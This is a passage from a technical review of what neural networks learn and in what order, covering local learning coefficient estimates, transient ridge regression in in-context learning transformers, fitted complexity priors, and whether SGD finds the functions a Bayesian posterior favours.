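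Existing theories of staged learning do not predict these falls in the LLC. Deep linear networks learn progressively more complicated approximations, and the usual example of a Bayesian phase transition is a switch to a solution with lower loss and a higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they consider a full account of these stages an open problem.

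The falls also count against inferring preferences from the order of learning. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression model's loss fell by 0.12 and its LLC by 56.4. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, both changes lower the free energy at any number of examples. If the estimates are right, a Bayesian learner with enough data would prefer the solution at step 320,000 to the one training reached earlier, at step 40,000.

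### One attention head at a time

The LLC of a whole model can hide opposite changes in its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a refined LLC, computed by varying only the weights of one head. The refined LLC can also use the loss on data other than the training set. In the earlier model $f(x) = ax_1 + bx_2$, the refined LLC of $b$ is 1/2 on ordinary data and zero on data where $x_2$ is always zero.

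They applied this to the 16 heads of a language model with the same design as Hoogland and colleagues'. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Clustering the curves by shape recovered the types of head that other methods had identified, such as previous-token and induction heads. In the second layer, heads with low final values tended to carry out simple procedures such as induction or matching brackets. Heads with high values had memorised many multigrams, common token sequences that may contain gaps.

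By this measure, the model learned some complicated things before simpler ones. It was already predicting multigrams in its second stage, but the induction heads, which had lower final values, formed in the fourth. This may be because induction needs heads in two layers to work together, which measuring a single head does not capture. Learning multigrams may also have reduced the loss more early in training than learning induction would have.

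The refined LLC, like the ordinary one, depends on the data. When measured on computer code, it rose for the induction heads and fell for the memorising heads in the second layer. Two induction heads with nearly equal values on the training data had different values on code. Wang and colleagues disabled each in turn and found that the one with the higher value on code mattered more for repeated patterns of punctuation and symbols.

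Some early learning also disappeared. At step 8,500, one first-layer head mainly helped to predict one set of multigrams. By the end of training, it mainly helped to predict a different set, which involved closing brackets. Wang and colleagues believe their estimates rank the heads correctly, but they can't guarantee that the values are accurate.

### Simple statistics first

In 2024, Belrose and colleagues offered a general reason why networks might learn simple statistics first. They expanded the expected loss as a sum in which each term multiplies a statistic of the data by a derivative of the loss. The first terms involve averages, the next how pairs of pixels vary together, and later ones larger groups of pixels. A term of order $n$ is divided by $n!$, so the low-order terms should account for most of the part of the loss that depends on the data at the start of training. The argument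 assumes that the derivatives are well behaved at initialisation.

Belrose and colleagues' experiments were consistent with this. In the experiment with edited images described earlier, the networks followed the simple statistics from about step 16 to step 4,096, most strongly at step 512. The researchers also generated images that matched only the averages and pairwise statistics of each class. Networks trained on real photographs got better at classifying these images at first and later got worse.

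For text, the corresponding statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia language models on text generated from single-token or pair frequencies. Over training, the loss on this text fell, rose, and then fell again as the models learned to infer its statistics from the earlier part of the text. So a network's early reliance on a simple statistic is a poor guide to what it will do after more training.

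Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that the networks may have no special preference for simplicity here. They may instead be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and nature or the way we collect data may make those patterns simple. Models of different sizes and architectures all progress from single tokens to pairs and triples. This fits the suggestion, since the models all learn from human text, but it would also fit a preference that the architectures share.

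### From broad categories to narrow ones

An artificial language allows tighter control over the data. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (June 2026) trained very small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, on sentences made of four categories of token in a fixed order. Each category had 40 tokens. Three of the categories split into halves of 20, and a token from one half could appear only with tokens from the matching halves. The last two categories split again into groups of 10, which also had to match.

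One model learned the four broad categories by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the groups of 10 by step 134,000. On average, a hundred other models learned them in the same order. At step 15,000, one of these hundred gave its highest probabilities for the last position to exactly the 40 tokens of the right broad category, but mixed the permitted and forbidden ones together. The network generalised too broadly at first and later narrowed its predictions.

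But the broad patterns also reduce the loss the most. Knowing the category saves at least 2 bits on each of three or more tokens. Knowing the half saves 1 bit on each of two tokens, and knowing the group of 10 saves 1 bit on a single token. The network learns the patterns that save the most bits first, so a preference for abstraction isn't needed to explain the result.

The researchers also rearranged the first three categories in six ways and found the same progression. This rules out an effect of word order, but it doesn't test whether savings explain the progression, because the savings are the same in every arrangement. A better test would split each half into ten groups of two tokens. The narrow pattern would then save 3.3 bits per sentence, compared with 2 for the halves. If the networks still learned the halves first, savings alone could not explain that order, although ten groups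 are also harder to learn than two.

### Frequency, learning rates and optimisers

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a formula for how frequency and strength combine. They trained networks on mixtures of linear regression tasks. If task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and its feature $j$ has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, the feature's utility is

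$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}.$$

They proved that the best network with $N$ hidden units keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, and they expect a network to learn features in order from highest utility to lowest during training.

Suppose task A makes up 90% of the data and has features of strength 1 and 0.2, while task B has one feature of strength 1. The utilities are 0.9, 0.18 and 0.1, so a network with two units keeps both of A's features and not B's. If B's share rises to 20%, the utilities become 0.8, 0.16 and 0.2, and a network with the same architecture keeps B's feature instead of A's weaker one.

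Huang and colleagues then added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and varied how frequent and complex the tasks were. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In the regression experiments, small networks briefly learned a rare task, then lost it while training on common ones. So a network may be able to represent a pattern but never learn it because other patterns keep displacing it.

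Giving different weights different learning rates can also change the order, whereas a single small learning rate scales the speed of every pattern equally. In the model with targets 4 and 1 and a start of 0.001, the stronger coefficient reaches half its target at time 2.1 and the weaker one at time 6.9. If we multiply the learning rate of the weaker coefficient's weight by five, that coefficient gets there first, at time 1.4, and the final function stays the same.

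Changing the optimiser can do the same without anyone choosing separate rates. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that makes the separate components of each weight update about equally large. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns a pattern of strength $s$ in time proportional to $1/s$, while a simplified version of Muon takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. If one pattern has strength 4 and another has strength 1, gradient descent therefore learns the stronger pattern four times as fast as the weaker one, and simplified Muon learns it half as fast as the weaker one.

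The optimiser also affected which pattern the trained network relied on. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit, so that both the shape and the pixel identified the label. They then tested the networks on images where the shape and the pixel indicated different digits. Networks trained with SGD mostly followed the shape, and those trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. The SGD networks had also relied on the shape alone for longer during training, so in this case the order of learning matched the final preference. But both depended on the optimiser, so they are evidence about the effective prior, not the initialisation prior.

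### Controls that could reveal a preference

The first step is to make the patterns equally useful. *Sometimes less is more* defines a feature's predictivity as the fraction of examples in which it matches the label, and its availability as how easily a model can extract it. The 2020 experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* gave every feature perfect predictivity, and the networks relied entirely on the simplest one. Scrambling that feature reduced their performance to chance, while scrambling all the others had no effect.

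This is better evidence of a preference than order alone, because frequency and predictivity can't explain the result. Availability still could, and it depends partly on how researchers encode the inputs. In the digit experiment, making the pixel brighter changed which optimiser gave better accuracy on the shapes alone. To rule this out, researchers would need to vary the scale of each feature and, where possible, swap the inputs that carry the features.

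Another control is to reverse the learning order. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it.

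Part of the remaining gap came from the measurement. A network can compute parity through many different intermediate steps, which a measure of parity alone misses. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the patterns of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in networks that learned both features together. Order and complexity therefore both mattered. But the experiment measured how strongly a network represents a feature it has already learned, and *Representation biases* (2025) asks whether such differences should be called "bias", since they also reflect real differences in the computations.

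A more direct test trains a network on data that two patterns fit equally well, then checks which pattern the network follows where they disagree. It needs several initialisations, optimisers and data set sizes. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, roughly when the bits saved by better predictions exceed the extra bits needed to describe the complex feature. If a complex feature takes 200 extra bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the two are equal at 2,000 examples.

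When a training run never repeats an example, later checkpoints have also seen more data. Even a Bayesian learner with a fixed prior could move from a simple feature to a complex one as it saw more data. To separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training, researchers can train one network repeatedly on the same 1,000 examples and another on new examples throughout, then compare them after the same number of steps.

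## Can a prior be fitted to a whole training run?

We can fit a prior to a whole training run if we choose the hypotheses and the prior's mathematical form in advance. A model with three fitted numbers can then reproduce the predictions of small transformers over most of their training. But we assumed the form of the preference, so the fit measures only its strength, and a quite different prior can explain much of the same behaviour.

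The evidence comes from transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. If the training data contain a moderate number of different problems, these networks first behave as if any problem were possible, and later as if only the training problems existed.

### Two predictors and their priors over tasks

As in the regression experiment described earlier, the transformer must infer a hidden linear rule, called a task, from the $(x, y)$ pairs in each input and apply it to a new $x$. Researchers draw a fixed set of tasks from a standard normal distribution, and every training input uses one task from that set.

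The memorising predictor is a Bayesian learner that knows the set of tasks. It gives each task in the set the same prior weight and all other tasks none, then averages the tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs in the input. The generalising predictor is a Bayesian learner that knows only the normal distribution, so it gives some weight to every possible task, and its best prediction is ridge regression.

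Suppose each task is a single slope, the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the noise has a variance of 0.125. The input contains one pair, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$. The memorising predictor estimates a slope of 0.999, because −1 fits the pair far worse than 1. The generalising predictor estimates 0.44. Now suppose the true slope is 0.5, which is not in the training set. After 16 such pairs, the generalising predictor estimates 0.496, while the memorising predictor stays at 1.

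For any finite set of tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, so it is puzzling that training produces the generalising predictor even temporarily.

Each predictor contains a prior over tasks, and the network may also have a prior over the two predictors. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) estimates the prior over tasks from a transformer's own predictions, feeding them back into the network for 56 steps. As the number of training tasks grew, the estimated prior moved from the training set towards the normal distribution. With 32 tasks, the network first approximated the generalising predictor and later the memorising one. The rest of this section concerns the prior over predictors.

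### Transient ridge regression

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on tasks with eight coefficients. Each input contained 16 pairs. The number of tasks ranged from 1 to 32,768 ($2^{15}$) across runs, and one more run used unlimited tasks. All runs started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps.

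With 16 to 128 training tasks, the networks' error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor. Carroll and colleagues call this pattern transient ridge. The error was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and about step 14,700 with 128. With very few tasks, the networks memorised without first approaching ridge regression. With 362 or more, they reached ridge regression and stayed there, and the runs with 182 and 256 tasks ended between the two predictors.

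Carroll and colleagues also studied how the networks' behaviour on familiar tasks developed. One task appeared in every training set, so they generated 512 inputs from it and recorded each network's 8,192 predictions at about 2,200 checkpoints. They then analysed all the runs together using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the predictions vary most.

The first direction mostly tracked progress in training. The second tracked the difference between the memorising and generalising predictors, although the analysis used neither predictor. As the number of tasks rose towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning to the memorising predictor.

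The two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and random drift can produce similar bends in this kind of analysis. Carroll and colleagues consider the bends meaningful because they coincide with the lowest error on new tasks.

Their explanation is the free energy trade-off, in which a Bayesian learner moves from a solution with a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) to one with a lower loss as data accumulate. This explanation requires the memorising solution to have the higher LLC when transient ridge occurs.

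The LLC depends on a network's weights, so they couldn't calculate it for the ideal predictors. Instead, they used the network trained on unlimited tasks to represent the ridge solution, and the final networks from runs with few tasks to represent the memorising solutions. The LLC of the memorising solutions rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge solution around the point where transient ridge began, as the explanation requires.

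But above 32 tasks it levelled off, which surprised them. They suggest that these networks may have learned the memorising predictor only partially. The trade-off could still explain why the switch came later with more tasks, because the difference in loss between the two predictors keeps shrinking.

The LLC estimates have other weaknesses. At the final checkpoints of runs with few tasks, the sampler had not fully converged. Above the threshold, no network memorised its tasks, so there was no memorising solution to measure. Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC throughout training. In some runs the estimate spiked around the step with the lowest error on new tasks, which is consistent with a switch to a more complex solution. In runs with more tasks the spike was weak or absent, possibly because a general fall in the LLC at that stage hid it.

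The threshold is a problem for the Bayesian explanation. A Bayesian learner should eventually memorise any finite number of tasks, as long as the network can represent the memorising predictor accurately enough. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons why their networks did not. The networks may have been too small, been trained too briefly, or become harder to change. Training may also differ from Bayesian learning. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so size may play some part, but the researchers reached no firm conclusion.

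### A prior over the two predictors

Carroll and colleagues explain the direction of the switch but do not fit a prior. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts the transformer's outputs. It averages the predictions of two hypotheses, the memorising and generalising predictors, weighting each by its posterior probability after $N$ training steps.

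The prior probability of a predictor $Q$ is

$$P(Q) \propto 2^{-K(Q)^\beta},$$

where $K(Q)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. To estimate it, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a short Python program, compressed the program and any data it needed with four standard tools, and took the smallest size in bits. The memorising predictor needs a table of all the training tasks. For 64 tasks with eight coefficients of 32 bits each, the table takes 16,384 bits before compression. The generalising predictor needs no such table, so its size does not depend on the number of tasks.

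The exponent $\beta$, which allows for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer, has a large effect on the odds. Suppose the memorising predictor takes 10,000 bits and the generalising one 2,500. With $\beta = 1$, the prior odds for the generalising predictor are $2^{7{,}500}$ to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, 10,000 and 2,500 become 100 and 50, so the odds are $2^{50}$ to 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, they are only about 8 to 1.

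We also have to specify how much evidence each training step provides, which is usually unclear for neural networks. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss falls as a power law, so that after $N$ steps it exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. They derive from this that $N$ steps count as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ full observations. With $\alpha = 0.5$, training for 100 times as long provides only ten times as much evidence.

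The natural logarithm of the posterior odds for the memorising predictor is then

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - C, \qquad C = \left(K_{\text{mem}}^\beta - K_{\text{gen}}^\beta\right)\log 2.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the generalising predictor's average loss on training tasks minus the memorising predictor's, and $C$ is the complexity gap. The posterior probability of the memorising predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. Early in training, the complexity gap dominates and the model favours the generalising predictor. If $\Delta L$ is positive, the evidence eventually outweighs the gap as $N$ grows.

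### When the network should switch

The two predictors are equally probable when $\eta = 0$, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the ratio in brackets is 1,000, the switch comes at $N^* = 1{,}000^2$, or one million steps. Doubling the complexity gap doubles the ratio and so quadruples $N^*$ to four million. If every step counted equally ($\alpha = 0$), doubling the gap would only move the switch from step 1,000 to step 2,000.

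The example with $\beta = 0.5$ gives a complexity gap of about 34.7. If $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 0.0347, the ratio of the gap to $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 1,000. Under the model, the memorising predictor has a probability of about three in 100 million at 250,000 steps. Its probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 880,000 and 1.13 million steps.

Adding tasks delays the switch because it lengthens the table, which widens the complexity gap, and makes the two predictors more alike, which shrinks $\Delta L$. If the gap doubled and $\Delta L$ halved, the switch in the example would move from one million steps to 16 million. The model therefore predicts that the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks and can become so long that no practical training run reaches the switch.

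This suggests an answer to the question that Carroll and colleagues left open. Networks above the threshold might still be moving towards memorising, just very slowly. To check, Wurgaft and colleagues defined a relative distance

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{gen}} - d_{\text{mem}}}{d}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{mem}}$ are the distances from the network's predictions to those of the two predictors, and $d$ is the distance between the predictors themselves. It is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one.

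In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance kept rising even though the networks were still getting closer to the generalising predictor, because they were approaching the memorising predictor faster. For example, if $d = 4$ and the distances to the generalising and memorising predictors fall from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3, the relative distance rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. Such a rise does not guarantee that the network will eventually memorise its tasks.

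### How well the model fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on three families of tasks. The first was regression. In the second, the network predicted the next ball drawn from an urn, given the previous draws. The memorising predictor infers which training urn the balls probably came from, while the generalising predictor adds one to the count of each type of ball, as in Laplace's rule. In the third, the network had to label an item, which it could do by recalling the label from training or copying it from a similar item earlier in the input.

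A condition map shows the network's behaviour for every combination of training step and number of tasks. Each map covered 11 training runs, with 4 to 4,096 tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformer's predictions in 80% of the combinations and kept the other 20% for testing. An earlier method fitted a separate weight for every combination, which would have meant over 900 weights for many of these maps.

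The 72 maps cover different network widths, input lengths and task dimensions. The table shows the average fit.

| Task family | Match with the transformer's predictions | Correlation between posterior probability and relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is the stronger evidence. When the two predictors nearly agree, any weighting of them matches the transformer's predictions about equally well, so a good match is weak evidence that the posterior probabilities are right. The relative distance is a more direct test, and the researchers did not use it to fit the parameters. But the test combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so the results do not show that the parameters would work for a new architecture or data set. All the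 predictions were also for tasks from the training set.

The predicted switching times were accurate for most of the urn runs, but not for those with 256 and 512 tasks. To see the switch in those runs, Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for two million and ten million steps with a decreasing learning rate.

At a constant learning rate, networks often stopped partway between the two predictors, although under the model they should go all the way to memorising. Decreasing the learning rate could bring them closer to the predicted path. In one regression experiment, this worked when the learning rate rose to its maximum over the first 500 steps, but not when the rise took 5,000. The same architecture and data can therefore produce different paths, which a fixed prior with the same rule for counting evidence can't explain.

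### What the fit tells us about the prior

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the strength of the complexity penalty, $\beta$, and the rate at which evidence accumulates, which depends on $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. They assumed the two hypotheses, compressed size as the measure of complexity, and the form $2^{-K^\beta}$. A good fit supports the whole model but doesn't establish each part separately.

They tested the model's parameters by removing one at a time. Without $\beta$, the prior is $2^{-K}$, and the model penalises complexity far more than the transformer does. Without $\alpha$, evidence grows in proportion to training steps, and the model switches to memorising much too quickly. Removing $\gamma$ also makes the fit worse. These results count against the simplest version of the universal prior in this model. But the researchers tried no other measure of complexity, so we don't know whether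 compressed size fits better than an alternative such as the number of tasks.

In three classification conditions, compressed size did not explain the transformers' preference for memorising. The two programs were about the same size when there were few tasks, yet the transformers strongly favoured memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in these conditions. Their model then fitted well, though it still underestimated memorising in some cases. Copying a label from a similar item takes few lines of Python, but it may be harder for a transformer to learn than a short list. Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simple relation between program length and difficulty for a transformer, and they describe this as a crucial limitation.

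The value of $\beta$ also depends on the units used for program length. With $\beta = 0.5$, programs of 10,000 and 2,500 bits gave prior odds of $2^{50}$ to 1. Measured in bytes, the same programs give odds of about $2^{18}$ to 1. Fitting the model in bytes would generally give different parameters, so $\beta$ is not a property of the network alone.

Comparisons between networks that use the same units are more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues found that $\beta$ fell roughly exponentially as they widened the transformers' feedforward layers, the parts that process each position separately. Wider networks also memorised more. The researchers suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less. But $\beta$ would also reflect anything else that makes it easier for a wide network to store a table, so it may partly measure capacity or ease of training.

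The fitted prior also does not describe the untrained network. At $N = 0$, the model predicts that the network will behave almost exactly like the generalising predictor, but an untrained transformer does not. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore excluded the earliest part of each run, before a mixture of the two predictors could describe the network reasonably well. They fitted an effective prior over two predictors for the period in which those predictors are the main candidates.

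Other tasks need more than two predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied sequences in which each state depends on the one before. It compared the transformer with four predictors. Each predictor either memorised or generalised, and used either the frequencies of single states or the transitions between them. In some runs, the transformer briefly resembled a memorising predictor based on single states before it learned the transitions. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their model to extend easily to four predictors, but they have not done this.

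### A different prior for the same behaviour

Turnbull and Simon's *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains transient ridge without invoking two competing hypotheses. They studied kernel regression, in which the features stay fixed. They wrote the memorising predictor as a sum of polynomial terms in the input values and found that the kernel learns the low-degree terms first.

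The first term multiplies the average training task by the new $x$. The next important term, of degree three, multiplies each $y$ in the input by its own $x$ and by the new $x$. This gives a rough estimate of the current task and so approximates ridge regression. Terms of higher degree depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as their skewness and kurtosis (how often extreme values occur), and move the estimate towards the nearest training task. The kernel generalises at first because it has learned only part of the memorising predictor.

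The approximation to ridge regression is far from perfect. With 16 pairs and eight coefficients, the degree-three term recovers an average of 16/(16 + 8 + 1), or 64%, of the true task.

A fixed kernel corresponds to a Gaussian process prior, as we saw with linear models. Here, that prior gives low-degree terms more variance than high-degree ones, so it weights the parts of one function, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' prior weights two complete predictors. Under either prior, a network can generalise first and memorise later, so we cannot tell from that sequence which prior describes the network better.

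Changing the training tasks can distinguish between the two accounts. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks, all with a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. One set had the kurtosis of an ordinary random sample, one had 30% of that, and one had none. All the networks first approached ridge regression. The network trained on the set with ordinary kurtosis started memorising first, the one trained on reduced kurtosis started later, and the one trained on no kurtosis kept generalising throughout training.

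The training tasks enter Wurgaft and colleagues' formula only through the size of the compressed table and the difference in loss. A table of 256 tasks should compress to about the same size whatever its kurtosis. Turnbull and Simon also report that the memorising predictor's loss differed only slightly between the sets, too little to explain the delay. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with compressed size as the measure of complexity, though nobody has fitted the two-predictor model to these runs.

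Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on an even smaller set of four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorised the original four after a billion training inputs.

But a fixed kernel isn't a complete account of transformers either. Models with fixed features have great difficulty reaching the memorising stage, which transformers reach fairly easily. Turnbull and Simon's theory correctly predicted the order in which the three transformers would start to memorise, but not how many steps this would take. It also covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

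### Comparing the two measures of complexity

Carroll and colleagues and Wurgaft and colleagues both explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Carroll and colleagues measure complexity with the LLC, which depends on the data and on how a particular network implements a predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues use compressed size, which depends on how a person wrote the predictor in Python. Compressed size is the same for every network, so the architecture can change the complexity gap only through the exponent $\beta$.

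The two kinds of complexity also enter the posterior odds differently. The free energy formula multiplies the LLC by $\log n$, so its complexity penalty grows with the amount of data, while the penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' model is part of a fixed prior. If we treat training steps as data, $\log n$ rises by only two-thirds between 1,000 and 100,000 steps. Adjusting $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ could probably hide much of the difference between the two penalties, so a good fit of one formula is weak evidence against the other.

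Nobody has yet tested whether measured LLC gaps track fitted complexity gaps. The closest evidence comes from Urdshals and colleagues, who found that language models with higher LLC estimates were harder to compress. But they compressed the weights of trained networks, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues compressed programs that people had written.

A direct test would use the same transformers for both measurements. Researchers would fit the two-predictor model to runs with different widths and numbers of tasks to get a complexity gap for each condition. They would then estimate the LLCs of a memorising and a generalising network of the same design, using the same inputs. If the LLC and the fitted prior measure the same thing, both gaps should grow with the number of tasks, and the LLC gap should shrink as the networks get wider, because $\beta$ shrinks with width.

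Ordinary training does not produce all the networks this test needs, because runs with many tasks never reach the memorising solution. Researchers could instead train networks to imitate each predictor directly, but these might implement the predictors differently from ordinarily trained networks.

Turnbull and Simon's sets of 256 tasks would make the test more demanding. Compressed size predicts almost the same complexity gap for sets with different kurtosis. If the memorising networks' LLCs were higher for the sets that took longer to memorise, the LLC would explain a delay that compressed size does not explain.

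## Does gradient descent choose the solutions that these measures favour?

Gradient descent often reaches these solutions in small classification tasks, but not reliably. If a few functions are far more probable than the rest under random weights, gradient descent usually reaches one of them. If the probabilities are less uneven, the optimiser, the step size and the scale of the starting weights can determine which function it reaches. The evidence for the local learning coefficient (LLC) is more limited and comes mostly from toy models.

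The LLC and the probabilities of functions under random weights both describe what a Bayesian learner would prefer, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. If gradient descent favours different functions, we could predict the wrong function even from a perfect measurement.

### When SGD would sample the posterior

SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler because its small batches make each step noisy. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the conditions for an exact match are that the noise is equally strong in all directions, stays the same as the weights change, and has the right overall size. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits while bouncing approximate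 samples from the posterior.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the average loss near the optimum is $hw^2/2$. The posterior variance of $w$ is then $1/(1000h)$. If the gradient noise has variance $s^2$, SGD with a small learning rate $\eta$ settles to a variance of about $\eta s^2/(2h)$. With $s^2 = 1$, the two variances are equal at $\eta = 0.002$. If the noise variance is 4 in another direction, SGD with the same learning rate has four times the posterior variance there. If the network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and SGD stops at a single point.

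This theory also describes movement around a single optimum, whereas choosing between functions usually involves optima that are far apart. Mingard and colleagues warn that analogies with physical systems in equilibrium may hold only after prohibitively long training. They prefer the simpler argument that if one function occupies a vastly larger region of weight space than another, more starting points probably lead to it. They compare this with evolution, which tends to first reach the RNA shapes that random sequences produce most often. This argument doesn't require equilibrium, but it applies only when the regions differ enormously in size.

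### Counting the functions that SGD finds

In their 2020 comparison, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. After each run, they recorded the network's labels for 100 test images and treated that list of labels as one of about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possible functions.

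One experiment compared a million SGD training runs of a network with a million samples from the Bayesian posterior, drawn using the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks with random weights. The two sets had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each set, and a function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Convolutional networks on clothing images and an LSTM on film reviews gave similar but somewhat looser matches.

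The agreement is impressive, but the 913 functions are not independent tests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so two learners that misclassify each image about equally often will also give similar probabilities to whole lists of labels. Small differences would also multiply on a larger test set. If two learners' probabilities of getting all 100 images right differ by a factor of 1.3, and further images behave the same way, the factor for 10,000 images is about 250 billion.

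In a third comparison, Mingard and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with tiny steps. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, so random weights predicted SGD's results better than an idealised theory of gradient descent did. They suspect that the theory's tiny steps explain the difference.

Randomising 20% of the training labels made the match much weaker. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The average error was 5.8% for the Bayesian samples and 13.4% for the trained networks. Random labels weaken the posterior's preference for a few functions, and the argument from region sizes should fail when that preference is weak.

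### Batch size, step size and optimiser

The Bayesian posterior does not depend on batch size, so it cannot explain the effects of changing it. With the optimiser Adam and a standard classification loss, the average error on the digits was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the most common functions very similar to those for batches of 128. With squared error, larger batches generalised better.

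The choice of optimiser mattered in a similar way. Adam and Adagrad found functions with nearly the same probabilities as each other, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

Mingard and colleagues call these effects second-order. That is reasonable when explaining why networks generalise at all, since random guessing would get 50% of the labels wrong. But the effects matter more when predicting which function a particular network will compute, because changing the batch size alone more than doubled the number of errors. In the ResNet-9 experiments described earlier, the scale of the starting weights changed accuracy by 26 points under SGD with a low learning rate.

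### Guessing the weights

Researchers can also remove gradient descent altogether with **guess-and-check**, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data. This gives an exact sample from the posterior for the initialisation prior, but the number of draws needed rises quickly with the amount of data. A learner that guessed labels at random would need about four billion tries to fit 32 images from two classes.

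The first experiments gave conflicting results. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues found that guessing generalised about as well as gradient descent, and better in wider networks, according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* notes that the tasks were very simple. In 2024, Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in the 2022 experiment. In their own tests, gradient descent did better than guessing, especially in wide networks.

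*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* suggests that the amount of data explains much of the conflict. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images. Yang and colleagues (2026) used far more data and estimated the volumes of good and bad solutions with a method from molecular simulation. In many of their models, typical solutions generalised at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* studied the range in between, using networks in which every weight is 1 or −1. It estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk becomes less likely to enter combinations it has already visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally, the accumulated adjustments to its chance of entering each one show how common that combination is. The experiments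 covered three convolutional designs, two image data sets and training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

Some of this convergence is to be expected whatever gradient descent prefers. If a random draw computes the correct function with probability $p$, guess-and-check needs at most about $1/p$ tries on average, so it considers about $1/p$ functions. A standard argument then puts its error at roughly

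$$\frac{\ln(1/p)}{n}$$

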